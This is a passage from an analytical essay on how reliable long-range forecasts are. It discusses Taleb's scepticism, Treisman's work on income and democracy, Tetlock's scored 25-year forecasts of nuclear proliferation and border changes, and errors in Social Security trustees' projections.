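Simon's side loses most of the 10-year and 25-year bets, and the extra fifteen years hardly change the odds, although he claimed that a longer bet would be safer. The table does not establish that metal prices drift upward either, because the periods overlap heavily and 108 years contain only four separate stretches of 25. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which analyses the bet as a financial trade, also concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his metals carefully.

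Simon's defenders can correctly answer that metals have become much cheaper measured in the hours of work needed to buy them, but most of that trend comes from rising wages. Simon's predictions of higher incomes and longer lives were safer than his prediction about the price of copper.

### Averages over many years

The LessWrong sceptic accepted that distant forecasts can also be better because averages vary less than single years. If the years are independent, the average of n years varies 1/√n as much as a single year.

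People often ask how scientists can predict the climate fifty years ahead when they cannot predict the weather a few weeks ahead. *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, lists this as a common confusion. The usual answer is that climate is average weather, and forecasting the average does not require forecasting any particular day.

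Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that a city's average August temperature varies by 1.5°C from one year to the next and that the city is warming by 0.3°C a decade. The chance that next August will be warmer than this one is 51%. The chance that a single August thirty years from now will be warmer is 66%. The chance that the average of ten Augusts will be higher than the average of the ten Augusts thirty years earlier is 91%. Part of the gain comes from the longer horizon and part from comparing ten-year averages instead of single years.

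Other errors grow with the forecast horizon. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2009) describes a study by Hawkins and Sutton that separates the sources of error in climate predictions. At short range, especially for a single place, most of the uncertainty comes from the natural ups and downs of the weather, which average out with time. The uncertainty from flawed models and from not knowing how much carbon dioxide people will emit starts small and grows. Next year's carbon dioxide level is easier to predict than the level in fifty years, because economies, technologies and societies can change a lot in between. Climate forecasts therefore do not keep improving indefinitely as the horizon lengthens.

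Averaging also helps much less when shocks last. If every shock to the oil price is permanent, a shock next year affects all the later years in the average. The average price over the next 25 years is then about three times as uncertain as next year's price, measured in logarithms. In Taleb's Extremistan, one extreme year can dominate the average over a generation, so a forecaster can have decades of data and still be badly wrong about the mean.

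### Returning to a normal level

Some quantities tend to return to a normal level after a shock, and the previous section showed that forecast errors for them stop growing. If such a quantity is already far from normal, a forecaster can sometimes also predict the direction in which it will change.

Suppose a quantity is 8 points above its normal level. Each year a tenth of the gap closes, and a random shock, typically 3 points in size, moves the quantity up or down. Next year it should fall by 0.8 points, which a single shock can easily hide, so the chance that it will be lower than it is now is about 61%. The chance is about 79% after ten years and about 86% after 25 years, when nearly all of the original gap has closed. Someone who predicts that an exceptional boom or slump will be over in ten years can therefore be more likely to be right than someone who predicts that it will end this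 year.

The difficulty is knowing what level is normal. A forecaster who takes the average of the past fifty years as normal assumes that whatever held the quantity near that average still does. Nothing obvious fixes the normal price of oil, so the LessWrong reader who doubted that this mechanism applied to Taleb's examples was probably right about oil, which is half of them.

### Democracy and economic development

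Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a case of long-range predictability in politics, where it might seem unlikely. *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman, 2020) used data going back to 1820 to compare a country's income per person with its chance of changing its form of government over the following years. One of its five measures of democracy was whether a country held at least minimally competitive elections. The estimated chance of moving to such elections was higher for an authoritarian country with an income of $10,000 per person than for one at $1,000, by the following amounts.

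| Period | Increase in the chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 10 |
| 10 years | 37 |
| 20 years | 69 |

The one-year estimates are close to zero on all five measures. The twenty-year estimates range from 23 points for full liberal democracy to 69 for competitive elections. Some increase is expected, because a country has twenty chances to change in twenty years. But an extra 1.5 points a year would add up to at most 30 points, well short of 69. The uncertainty in the one-year estimate is about as large as the estimate itself, so noise may explain part of this gap.

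Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, explains the delay by arguing that development makes a country ready for democracy, but an occasional event has to trigger the change. That event is usually the ruler's departure. Dictators who stay in power for a long time are rarely reformers, because reformers tend either to introduce democracy or to lose power early. If a dictator has, say, a 10% chance of leaving office in any one year, the trigger will probably not come next year, but it has an 88% chance of coming within twenty years.

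Treisman's leading example is Spain, where income per person quadrupled under Francisco Franco between 1939 and 1975. The country remained a dictatorship until he died, but within a few years it was among the highest-rated democracies. A forecaster who said in 1960 that Spain would be democratic within twenty years would have been right, while one who predicted every year that democracy would arrive in the next twelve months would have been wrong for well over a decade. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the ten years after the dictator left. The average gain was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

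Several oil-rich states in the Persian Gulf are exceptions to this pattern, having remained authoritarian since the 1970s despite some of the highest incomes in the world. So is Singapore, which has no oil. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that wealth helps democracies survive but saw no evidence that it creates them. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and their colleagues argued that both wealth and democracy result from institutions that go back about five hundred years. Treisman replies that the main results on both sides use data from 1950 to 2000, and that the link between income and democracy appears over a longer record and in periods of ten to twenty years. Who is right about causes matters less to a forecaster, since income can help predict democracy without producing it. But the cause matters a good deal when a country gets rich in a new way, as the Gulf states did.

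Forms of government change rarely, so "the same as now" is an excellent forecast for next year, and income adds almost nothing to it. Over twenty years that forecast becomes much weaker, and income becomes, in Treisman's words, "far more informative" than the current level of democracy. Using income therefore improves on the no-change forecast more over twenty years than over one, but a twenty-year forecast may still be wrong more often than a one-year forecast. Treisman also fitted his estimates to history after the fact, rather than testing forecasts that someone had made in 1820. His method, which assumes straight-line effects, gives some impossible results, such as increases of more than 100 percentage points in the chance that a democracy survives.

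Treisman generalized from this case in *What is predictable?*, a commentary on a study of long-range political forecasts by Tetlock and others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, summarizes his proposal. He argues that whether people can forecast something far ahead depends on its "causal regularity", the degree to which the same causes lead to the same results from one case to the next. Even amateurs get the answer right when the causes are very regular, nobody does when they are very irregular, and expert knowledge helps most in between. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons falls in that middle zone, since a country needs a fairly well-defined set of means and motives to build them, while borders change for too many different reasons to belong there.

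The idea is useful because it shifts attention from the length of a forecast to the process being forecast. But regularity is easier to recognize afterwards than in advance. Until the 1970s, oil producers were about as democratic as other countries, so a careful scholar at the time could have concluded that the link between income and democracy held for them too.

### When the trend breaks

Taleb's best answer is that the drift itself may change. In *The Black Swan* he tells of a turkey that people feed every day for a thousand days. Each meal strengthens its belief that people are kind to turkeys, and its confidence is highest just before it is killed for Thanksgiving. The table of drifts and errors at the start of this section has the same flaw as the turkey's reasoning, because every figure assumes that the next 25 years will have the same drift as the last 50.

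Simon called it almost certain that people in the future would live longer and earn more, provided there was no global war or political upheaval. Taleb could fairly reply that his book is about such events, and that a forecast excluding them leaves out most of what could go wrong.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that something breaks the trend for good. The trend will probably survive next year, so a forecaster looking one year ahead can ignore the possibility. But the chance that the trend will survive 25 years is only about 60%. The effect on the forecast depends on what follows the break. The next table uses the earlier example, with a drift of 2 points and shocks of 3, and gives the chance that the quantity will be higher after 25 years.

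| Yearly chance of a break | Chance that the trend lasts 25 years | Chance of a rise if a break stops the growth | Chance of a rise if a break reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 2% | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| 5% | 28% | 87% | 52% |

If the chance of a break in the trend is 2% a year, breaks that only stop the growth do little harm to the forecast of direction, because the years before the break have usually added enough. Breaks that reverse the growth lower the chance of getting the direction right to 77%, about the same as for next year's forecast. If the chance of a reversal is 5% a year, the forecast of direction 25 years ahead is no better than a coin toss, and Taleb's argument holds. Breaks harm the forecast of the size of the rise much sooner than the forecast of its direction. A break halfway through that stops the growth takes about 25 points off the expected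 rise, more than the typical error of 18 points that the forecaster would have published.

A trend's past record gives only a rough idea of how likely it is to break. If breaks happen in 5% of years, only about one trend in thirteen will last 50 years, so a trend that has lasted that long probably has a lower rate. But 36% of trends will last 50 years at a rate of 2%, and 61% at a rate of 1%, so a 50-year record is not enough to determine which of these two rates is correct. People also tend to notice trends because they have lasted, which makes any such estimate too optimistic.

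### Evidence for trusting a drift

The larger the yearly shocks are relative to the drift, the longer the record a forecaster needs. With shocks of typical size s and a drift of g a year, it takes (2s/g)² years of data for the estimated drift to be twice its own typical error. For solar modules that is nine years. With yearly shocks of 25%, as in the oil example of the previous section, and a drift of 2% a year, it is 625 years. Nobody has such a record for oil, so a projection that has the price rising by 2% a year for thirty years rests on a theory, not on the data.

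A single trend that has not yet broken gives little evidence of when it will, so evidence about breaks has to come mainly from other trends. Some of the 53 technologies did have breaks, but Farmer and Lafond found that these were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. They also found that the forecast errors shrank when the drift was estimated from longer records, up to sixteen years. If drifts changed often, using older data would have increased the errors. A fairer test would also include trends that looked just as convincing at the time and then failed.

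A trend with a known cause is a better basis for a forecast than one that has merely been smooth. If a country's large generations are now in their forties, a forecaster can expect more pensioners without needing a long record. The forecaster can also identify what could break the trend, such as a catastrophic epidemic, and judge how likely that is. A falling price usually has no such explanation, and the discoveries that keep it falling may stop.

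Taleb's two examples differ by this standard. No one has demonstrated a drift in oil prices over thirty years, whereas pension costs have a strong drift with a known cause, at least in the number of people to be paid. The deficit is harder to predict than the number of pensioners because it is the difference between two large sums, what the system pays out and what it collects. A change of a few percent in either can double the deficit or eliminate it, and a legislature can make such a change with one vote.

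## Base rates and a 25-year test on nuclear weapons and borders

Some events people want to foresee, such as a country's first nuclear test, have no trend to extend. For these, Taleb's critics have a different reply: a forecaster can estimate the chance of an event within 25 years without knowing the year. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compare this to structural engineering. An engineer cannot say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how fast the risk builds up from the steepness of the slope, the depth of the foundations, the type of soil and the severity of the storms.

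By the same calculation as for floods, a country with a 0.5% chance each year of declaring itself a nuclear power has about a 12% chance of doing so within 25 years, which is high enough to matter to a neighbour planning its defences. But the forecaster needs an annual rate, and history is a poor guide to the rate for nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964. India exploded a device in 1974 and Israel built an arsenal, but neither had declared itself a nuclear power by 1997. Someone in 1997 who counted open declarations over the previous 25 years would have found none and might have predicted none. India and Pakistan both tested weapons the next year. The rate also depends on which countries are counted. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that joined the declared nuclear powers after 1988, make up about 1.5% of the world's roughly 200 states, but 14% of a list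 of 21 plausible candidates.

A base rate is therefore only a starting point. Scored forecasts can show whether people can improve on it by knowing about particular countries, and Tetlock had collected some in 1988 and 1997.

### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their test as a contest between two schools, Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. Both are simplified types, and few people hold every view attributed to either. Tetlock's team cites Taleb among those who think long-range forecasting is impossible.

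Radical Skeptics believe that events too small for anyone to detect can change the course of history. They also believe that nobody can tell whether other forces will cancel such a change or amplify it. If they are right, forecasters who seem to see far ahead have been lucky, and their luck will not last. Skeptics also worry that research on long-range forecasting will falsely reassure governments that someone can foresee the distant future.

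Moderate Meliorists think people can get better at forecasting, though they accept that long-range forecasts often fail. They think many systems are less delicate than Skeptics suppose, because some forces hold a situation in place for decades, such as an alliance that makes a country feel safe without nuclear weapons. How long the stability lasts depends on outside shocks, which are sometimes partly predictable. Meliorists therefore expect forecasters to do well on some subjects in some periods and badly on others.

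The Skeptics run the greater risk of being proved wrong, because they predict no lasting skill, whereas Meliorists can accept almost any mixture of results. But Skeptics can still dismiss a success as a fluke, and Meliorists can blame a failure on small samples, untrained forecasters or an immature science.

### Tetlock's agreement with Taleb in 2015

Tetlock once agreed with Taleb about forecasts ten years ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he says there is no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict anything at that range "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the passage. Tetlock blames the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems", the kind of growing error that Taleb illustrates with billiard balls, and adds that the accuracy of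 experts in his own earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". In a class he taught that year, *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he said that five years ahead it is very hard to do appreciably better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and that those who manage it do no better than a simple extrapolation.

The book's wording is more careful than it may seem. By 2015, hardly anyone had scored political forecasts made ten years ahead, so "no evidence" was close to the truth, but it did not mean that such forecasts had failed. Accuracy can also decline toward chance and still be well above it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, went back to the scores in Tetlock's earlier book and found a smaller decline than he had first assumed. He also pointed out that most of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts would be due by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues say their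 paper might never have appeared without his prodding, and his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped pay for it.

After the forecasts came due, Tetlock changed his position. He and his co-authors now say that the earlier research had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile, and they claim the first systematic evidence of skill at 25 years. They claim this skill only for things that change slowly, on questions they selected with that in mind. The new results provide no evidence about ten-year forecasts of economic growth or elections.

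### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Tetlock questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years he asked how likely each country on a list was, within 5, 10 and 25 years, to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked how likely each country's borders were to change over the same periods. A change counted if a region broke away or if the line between two states moved through force or negotiation, and at least one other state had to recognize the result.

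The 25-year test was a side project, because few people expected to find any skill that far ahead. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Tetlock promised them anonymity. He classed people as experts largely on their own word. In 1988 they had to say that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, and in 1997 that they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. That gave him 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with 9 border experts. The others were also highly educated, so "non-expert" here means someone whose expertise was in another field.

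The two nuclear lists had 21 entries each, for a total of 42 questions. Five had come true after 25 years, but they involved only three countries. Pakistan and North Korea count twice each, and India counts once because Tetlock asked about it only in 1988. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, and these overlap too, since three involve Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia.

### How the forecasts scored

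Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed over that period. These are the average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" | Base rate known in hindsight | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
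| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 across all three horizons and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, but 2.5 times faster on borders. Averaging several people's answers improved the scores further, most of all at 25 years.

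The hindsight base rate is hard to beat because a forecaster who gives every country the same probability gets the best Brier score when that probability matches the true frequency. Doing better requires telling the countries apart. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true frequency. A forecaster who guessed 25% for every country on the nuclear list would have scored about 0.12 at 25 years, compared with 0.10 for the hindsight base rate.

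In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from better telling the two kinds of case apart. When experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate nuclear dangers, because their careers depend on those dangers, but the specialists exaggerated less than the non-experts did.

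A forecast that treats all countries alike is still easy to beat for anyone who reads a newspaper. The researchers name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as countries with evidence of an active weapons programme, and in 1988 India and Israel had undeclared weapons capabilities. Someone who gave each of these seven countries 50% and all the others 0% would have scored about 0.07 at 25 years, slightly better than the non-experts and slightly worse than the experts. The choice of 50% partly reflects hindsight, but the example suggests that much of the forecasters' skill lay in knowing which countries had an active programme or an undeclared capability.

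Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answers to about four questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or aid could make it stop. They think the experts would still deserve credit, because knowing which questions to ask is a large part of expertise.

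### The area under the ROC curve

Governments often act on a forecast once the probability passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the real events but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every threshold, the share of real events caught against the share of non-events that trigger false alarms. In their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a government that acts when the experts' five-year forecast reaches 30%. It would have caught 82% of the nuclear declarations, with false alarms in 4% of the cases where nothing happened.

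The area under the curve combines the results at all thresholds into one number, the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every event above every non-event gives 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-experts | 0.93 | 0.89 |
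| Borders | 0.86 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the nuclear experts did almost as well at 25 years as at 5, and their lead over the non-experts widened. On borders, forecasters still did much better than guessing at 25 years, but their advantage had shrunk by about a third.

The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who gave 2% to every country that later got the bomb and 1% to every other country would have a perfect area of 1, although the forecasts would have been useless as warnings. The five-year figures for nuclear weapons also rest on very little data, because only one of the declarations Tetlock had asked about, Pakistan's in 1998, came within five years of the survey. India declared in the same year but was not on the 1997 list. The 82% is nine of the eleven experts who gave a forecast for Pakistan in 1997.

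### Why nuclear weapons were easier than borders

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, attributes the experts' advantage to technical knowledge. He thinks people who follow Iran's nuclear programme in the news will miss or misread important details and underestimate how hard it is to build a weapon. Border disputes are easier for a layperson to understand, so specialists have less to add. This explanation is close to Treisman's point about causal regularity.

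Etel Solingen, a political scientist who studies why countries seek or give up nuclear weapons, offers another explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues describe in their reply. She suspects that the non-experts were thinking like neorealists, who hold that states must look after their own security because no world government protects them. On that view, any threatened country with the money and technology will eventually want a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 25 or more nuclear powers, but sixty years later there were nine. Specialists knew that domestic politics, sanctions and military threats often stop a programme. The average forecasts for 25 years ahead fit this explanation fairly well.

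| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

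A neorealist would have worried about all eight countries that did not go nuclear, and the non-experts gave six of them higher chances than the experts did. But Solingen's explanation accounts for only part of the experts' lead. Judging from these averages and the spread around them, about half of the lead came from the experts' lower forecasts for countries that never declared a bomb, and the rest from their higher forecasts for the three that did.

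Poast praises forecasters in both subjects for classifying more than 90% of cases correctly, meaning that their forecasts fell on the right side of 50%. For comparison, someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 92% of the time on nuclear weapons, against 96% for the experts, and about 85% of the time on borders, against 90% for the experts.

Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers stayed at peace with one another, so Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. It would be fairer to call it untested, because its condition was never met. Conditional forecasts are useful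 to governments, which want to know, for example, how sanctions would change the odds of an Iranian bomb, but a forecaster can make many of them without ever risking a bad score.

### Objections to the test

The most obvious weakness is the small sample. With 47 sets of answers and three new nuclear powers, one different decision in Pakistan or North Korea would have changed the scores considerably. Tetlock and colleagues agree, and say they mainly want to start a conversation about better studies. Their statistical tests probably make the nuclear result look firmer than it is, because they treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate cases, although a single event such as North Korea's 2006 nuclear test determines the outcome of several.

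They also propose that each school predict in advance how large the experts' advantage will be, measured as the average gap between experts and non-experts divided by the spread of that gap. For example, they suggest that Skeptics might expect 0 beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and that Meliorists might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4. If both predictions follow a bell curve, that result is about 800 times as likely under the Meliorists' prediction as under the Skeptics'. But an advantage measured on only 42 questions is itself uncertain by about 0.16, and allowing for this cuts the ratio to about five. Both predictions were also chosen after the results were known. The nuclear forecasts should move a Skeptic somewhat toward the Meliorists' view, and the border forecasts, where the experts had no advantage, should move a Meliorist slightly toward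 the Skeptics' view.

The answer scale caused another problem. A forecaster who thought an event had a 3% chance had to write 0% or 10%, and Tetlock told people who complained to round. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero, which literally means the event is impossible. The rounding hardly changes the Brier scores, because a 3% forecast of something that never happens scores only 0.0009. It matters far more for the logarithmic score, another common measure, which gives an infinite penalty for putting zero on an event that happens. For that score, the researchers counted each zero as 1%, and the nuclear experts still scored better.

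Rounding also makes it harder to see whether people understood how risk builds up. A 4% chance over five years grows to 18% over 25 years if the yearly risk stays the same, but a forecaster who believed this would have had to write 0% and 20%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, and the nuclear experts among them came closest to the correct figures.

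Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the questions, and skeptics can object that this biased the test. They wanted subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, which rules out trivial questions, such as whether Norway will build a bomb, and hopeless ones, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years. Skeptics can also object that even on this list, South Africa, Brazil and Sweden were easy to rule out as future nuclear powers, and that the experts' lead might vanish without them. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the lead remains if they score only the three countries that declared a bomb, if they add Iran, or if they also add Iraq, Syria and Libya. The wider sets are better evidence, because someone who predicts a bomb everywhere would get a perfect score if only the countries that declared one counted.

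The timing also helped the forecasters, because Tetlock first asked about borders in 1997, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had already broken up. If he had asked in 1988, they would have had to anticipate more than a dozen new states within four years, and their scores on borders would probably have been much worse. Taleb uses the end of the Soviet bloc as an example of a Black Swan.

Finally, the experts' advantage depends partly on how events happened to turn out. Iran did not declare a bomb by 2022, but the researchers thought it was the one country that had come close to a different outcome. When they rescored the forecasts as though it had declared one, the experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, because they had rated Iran as more likely than the non-experts had. Rescoring for an imagined arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced the advantage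 to 0.36. Tetlock and colleagues later replied that a chain reaction through the Arab world "and beyond" would quickly wipe out the experts' lead. That is plausible, but it goes further than the cases they calculated.

### Weak results at five years, better ones at twenty-five

The study's five-year scores come close to testing the claim about quantities, though it has no one-year forecasts to test it directly. On nuclear weapons, the experts did no better at five years than someone who always predicted no change. Their error was less than a third of the no-change forecaster's at ten years and less than half at 25 years, so it would have been wrong to dismiss them because of their five-year scores. Few countries declare a bomb in any five-year period, so knowledge of the subject barely affects the score, but it has more chance to affect it over a longer period.

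Forecasters could also be useful without being exact about dates. In 1997, one expert wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within about a year of that forecast, and North Korea did so nine years after it. The researchers chose this example after the fact, but the experts' average forecasts for the three countries show that others shared the view.

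The results on borders are closer to what Taleb would expect. Forecasters beat the hindsight base rate by about a third at five years but by only about a tenth at 25. People who had written about secession and border disputes did no better than colleagues from other fields, which supports Taleb's claim of an "empty-suit problem" among forecasters in this subject. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. The curve suggests that soon after 50 years, border forecasts will be no better than answering 50% to every question, while nuclear forecasts will still be better than that at 100 years. However, a curve fitted to three horizons is weak evidence for a claim about a century, and answering 50% is a poor way to forecast events that usually don't happen.

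The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody has since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the only base rate is zero. In his 2015 class, Tetlock suggested checking forecasts of such rare events for coherence. For example, a person who gives the same chance of being paralysed in a car accident in the next week as in the next year has made a mistake, whatever the true risk. The next table applies a similar check to the average forecasts by working out the constant yearly risk each one implies.

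| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Implied risk per year | Non-experts | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts' answers fit a steady risk of a little over 0.5% a year. The non-experts' answers imply a yearly risk that falls as the period gets longer, as happens when people start from a short-range figure and raise it too little. Averaging the answers of people who disagree about the yearly risk would also produce some of that fall.

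Coherent answers can still be wrong. The experts have scored better on nuclear war so far because they gave it a lower chance and it has not happened. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. The absence of nuclear war also doesn't prove that the experts were right about the risk. If the true chance had been 5% a year, ten times what they thought, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years.

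## How long-range projections of slow quantities turned out

Tetlock had only a handful of events involving nuclear weapons and borders to score. Slow quantities have a fuller record, because government agencies publish new projections of them every year or two, which can be checked against outcomes. Taleb's two examples, pension deficits and oil prices, both have long records, but the projections for each turned out very differently.

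### The date Social Security's reserves run out

Social Security, the American public pension system, pays benefits mainly from a tax on current wages. Any surplus goes into a reserve, which covers the gap in years when the tax falls short. If the reserve runs out, the law allows the system to pay only what it collects, which would be about 80% of promised benefits. A board of trustees, made up mostly of cabinet members, sends Congress an annual report with projections for the next 75 years.

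Congress has twice passed a Social Security rescue that was supposed to last for decades. Projections showed the 1977 rescue balancing the system for about 50 years, according to *Social Security* (Huston 2023), a Congressional Research Service analysis. But by 1980 the trustees were warning that the retirement fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982. After Congress passed the second rescue in 1983, the trustees projected that the system would stay solvent for the full 75-year projection period, to 2058. In *Actuarial Status of the Old-Age and Survivors Insurance and Disability Insurance Trust*, an official summary of that year's report, Ballantyne was more worried about the years up to 1987, when the reserve would still be small.

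The 1980s passed without a crisis, but the 75-year projection soon changed.

| Year of report | Year the reserves would run out |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Not within 75 years |
| 1985 | 2049 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1994 | 2029 |
| 1997 | 2029 |
| 2000 | 2037 |
| 2004 | 2042 |
| 2007 | 2041 |
| 2012 | 2033 |
| 2019 | 2035 |
| 2026 | 2034 |

Nobody can check these dates yet, but 2034 is close enough for a rough comparison. The trustees were nearer to it in 1997 than in 2004, even though they made the later projection with seven fewer years to go. In 1997 they also expected the reserves to peak in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Financing Reform*, and the peak came at the end of 2020. Some of that accuracy was luck, since the strong economy of the late 1990s pushed the projected dates later and the recession of 2007–09 moved them earlier again.

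The 2007 report, published in the same year as *The Black Swan*, was less accurate at short range. It projected that the cost of benefits would overtake tax income in 2017, but this happened in 2010.

The run-out date shifts so much because errors in the yearly deficits add up in the reserve. In 2025 the system spent $1,609 billion and took in $1,449 billion, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). A cost only 5% lower would have halved the shortfall.

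### Errors at one year and at twenty-five

Huston compared the trustees' central projections since 1983 with what happened. These are the average errors, in percent. The cost rate is the system's cost as a share of taxable payroll (the wages subject to the tax), and the reserve ratio is the reserve divided by one year's cost.

| Years ahead | Cost rate | Workers per beneficiary | Reserve ratio | Number of cost forecasts scored |
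|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 36 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 31 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 39.6 | 14 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 40.2 | 9 |
| 25 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 37.6 | 6 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 62.8 | 2 |

The trustees can predict next year quite well, so Taleb's premise that forecasters cannot do this fails here. His conclusion that they cannot foresee decades holds for the reserve, which the trustees have typically missed by about 40% at 15 to 25 years. It does not hold for the number of workers per beneficiary, where the average error is about 4% at five years, 6% at 25 and 7% at 30. Errors in the cost rate fall in between. The long-range figures come from a small number of overlapping forecasts, so the dip at 15 years probably means little.

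Taleb wrote about the deficit, which is harder to predict than the cost. For 2026 the trustees expect a cost of 15.37% of taxable payroll and income of 12.91%, a deficit of 2.46 points. The average one-year errors in cost and income are 0.17 and 0.10 points, which together could change next year's deficit by about a tenth. At 25 years the average errors are 1.71 and 0.22 points, which together could raise or lower a deficit of that size by nearly 80%.

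Even so, the trustees did better than a forecast of no change would have. The 1983 report's projection of the cost rate 38 years ahead was off by 1.6 percentage points. The rate was a little over 11% of taxable payroll in the mid-1980s and is now above 14%, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about three points.

### Demography, the economy and Congress

The trustees also publish a 75-year balance, the average gap between income and cost over the whole period as a percentage of taxable payroll. It fell from a surplus of 0.02 percent in the 1983 report to a deficit of 3.61 percent in the 2023 report. Huston reproduces the official breakdown of the change.

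| Cause | Change in the 75-year balance, in points |
|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year window forward | −2.32 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −1.07 |
| Disability | −0.45 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | +0.11 |
| Legislation | +0.06 |
| Methods | +0.05 |

The largest item comes from the yearly change in the period covered. Each report drops one past year and adds a new one at the far end, when there will be more pensioners per worker, so the balance gets worse even if every forecast comes true. An actuary could have predicted this in 1983. The other items together worsened the balance by 1.30 points, and the economy accounts for most of that.

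The demographic total is tiny because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Demographic revisions improved the balance by 0.83 points between 1984 and 1995 and worsened it by 0.72 points between 1996 and 2023. The trustees would have seemed too pessimistic about population to someone who looked only at the first period, and too optimistic to someone who looked only at the second.

The effects of legislation also add up to almost nothing, but only because Congress has passed no major reform since 1983. The 1983 law improved the balance by 1.84 points in one year, more than all the forecasting errors of the next forty years combined. The trustees' projections assume that the law stays the same. If Congress raises the tax in 2033, the reserves will not run out in 2034 as projected, but the forecast will still have been useful.

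### The audit of 2015

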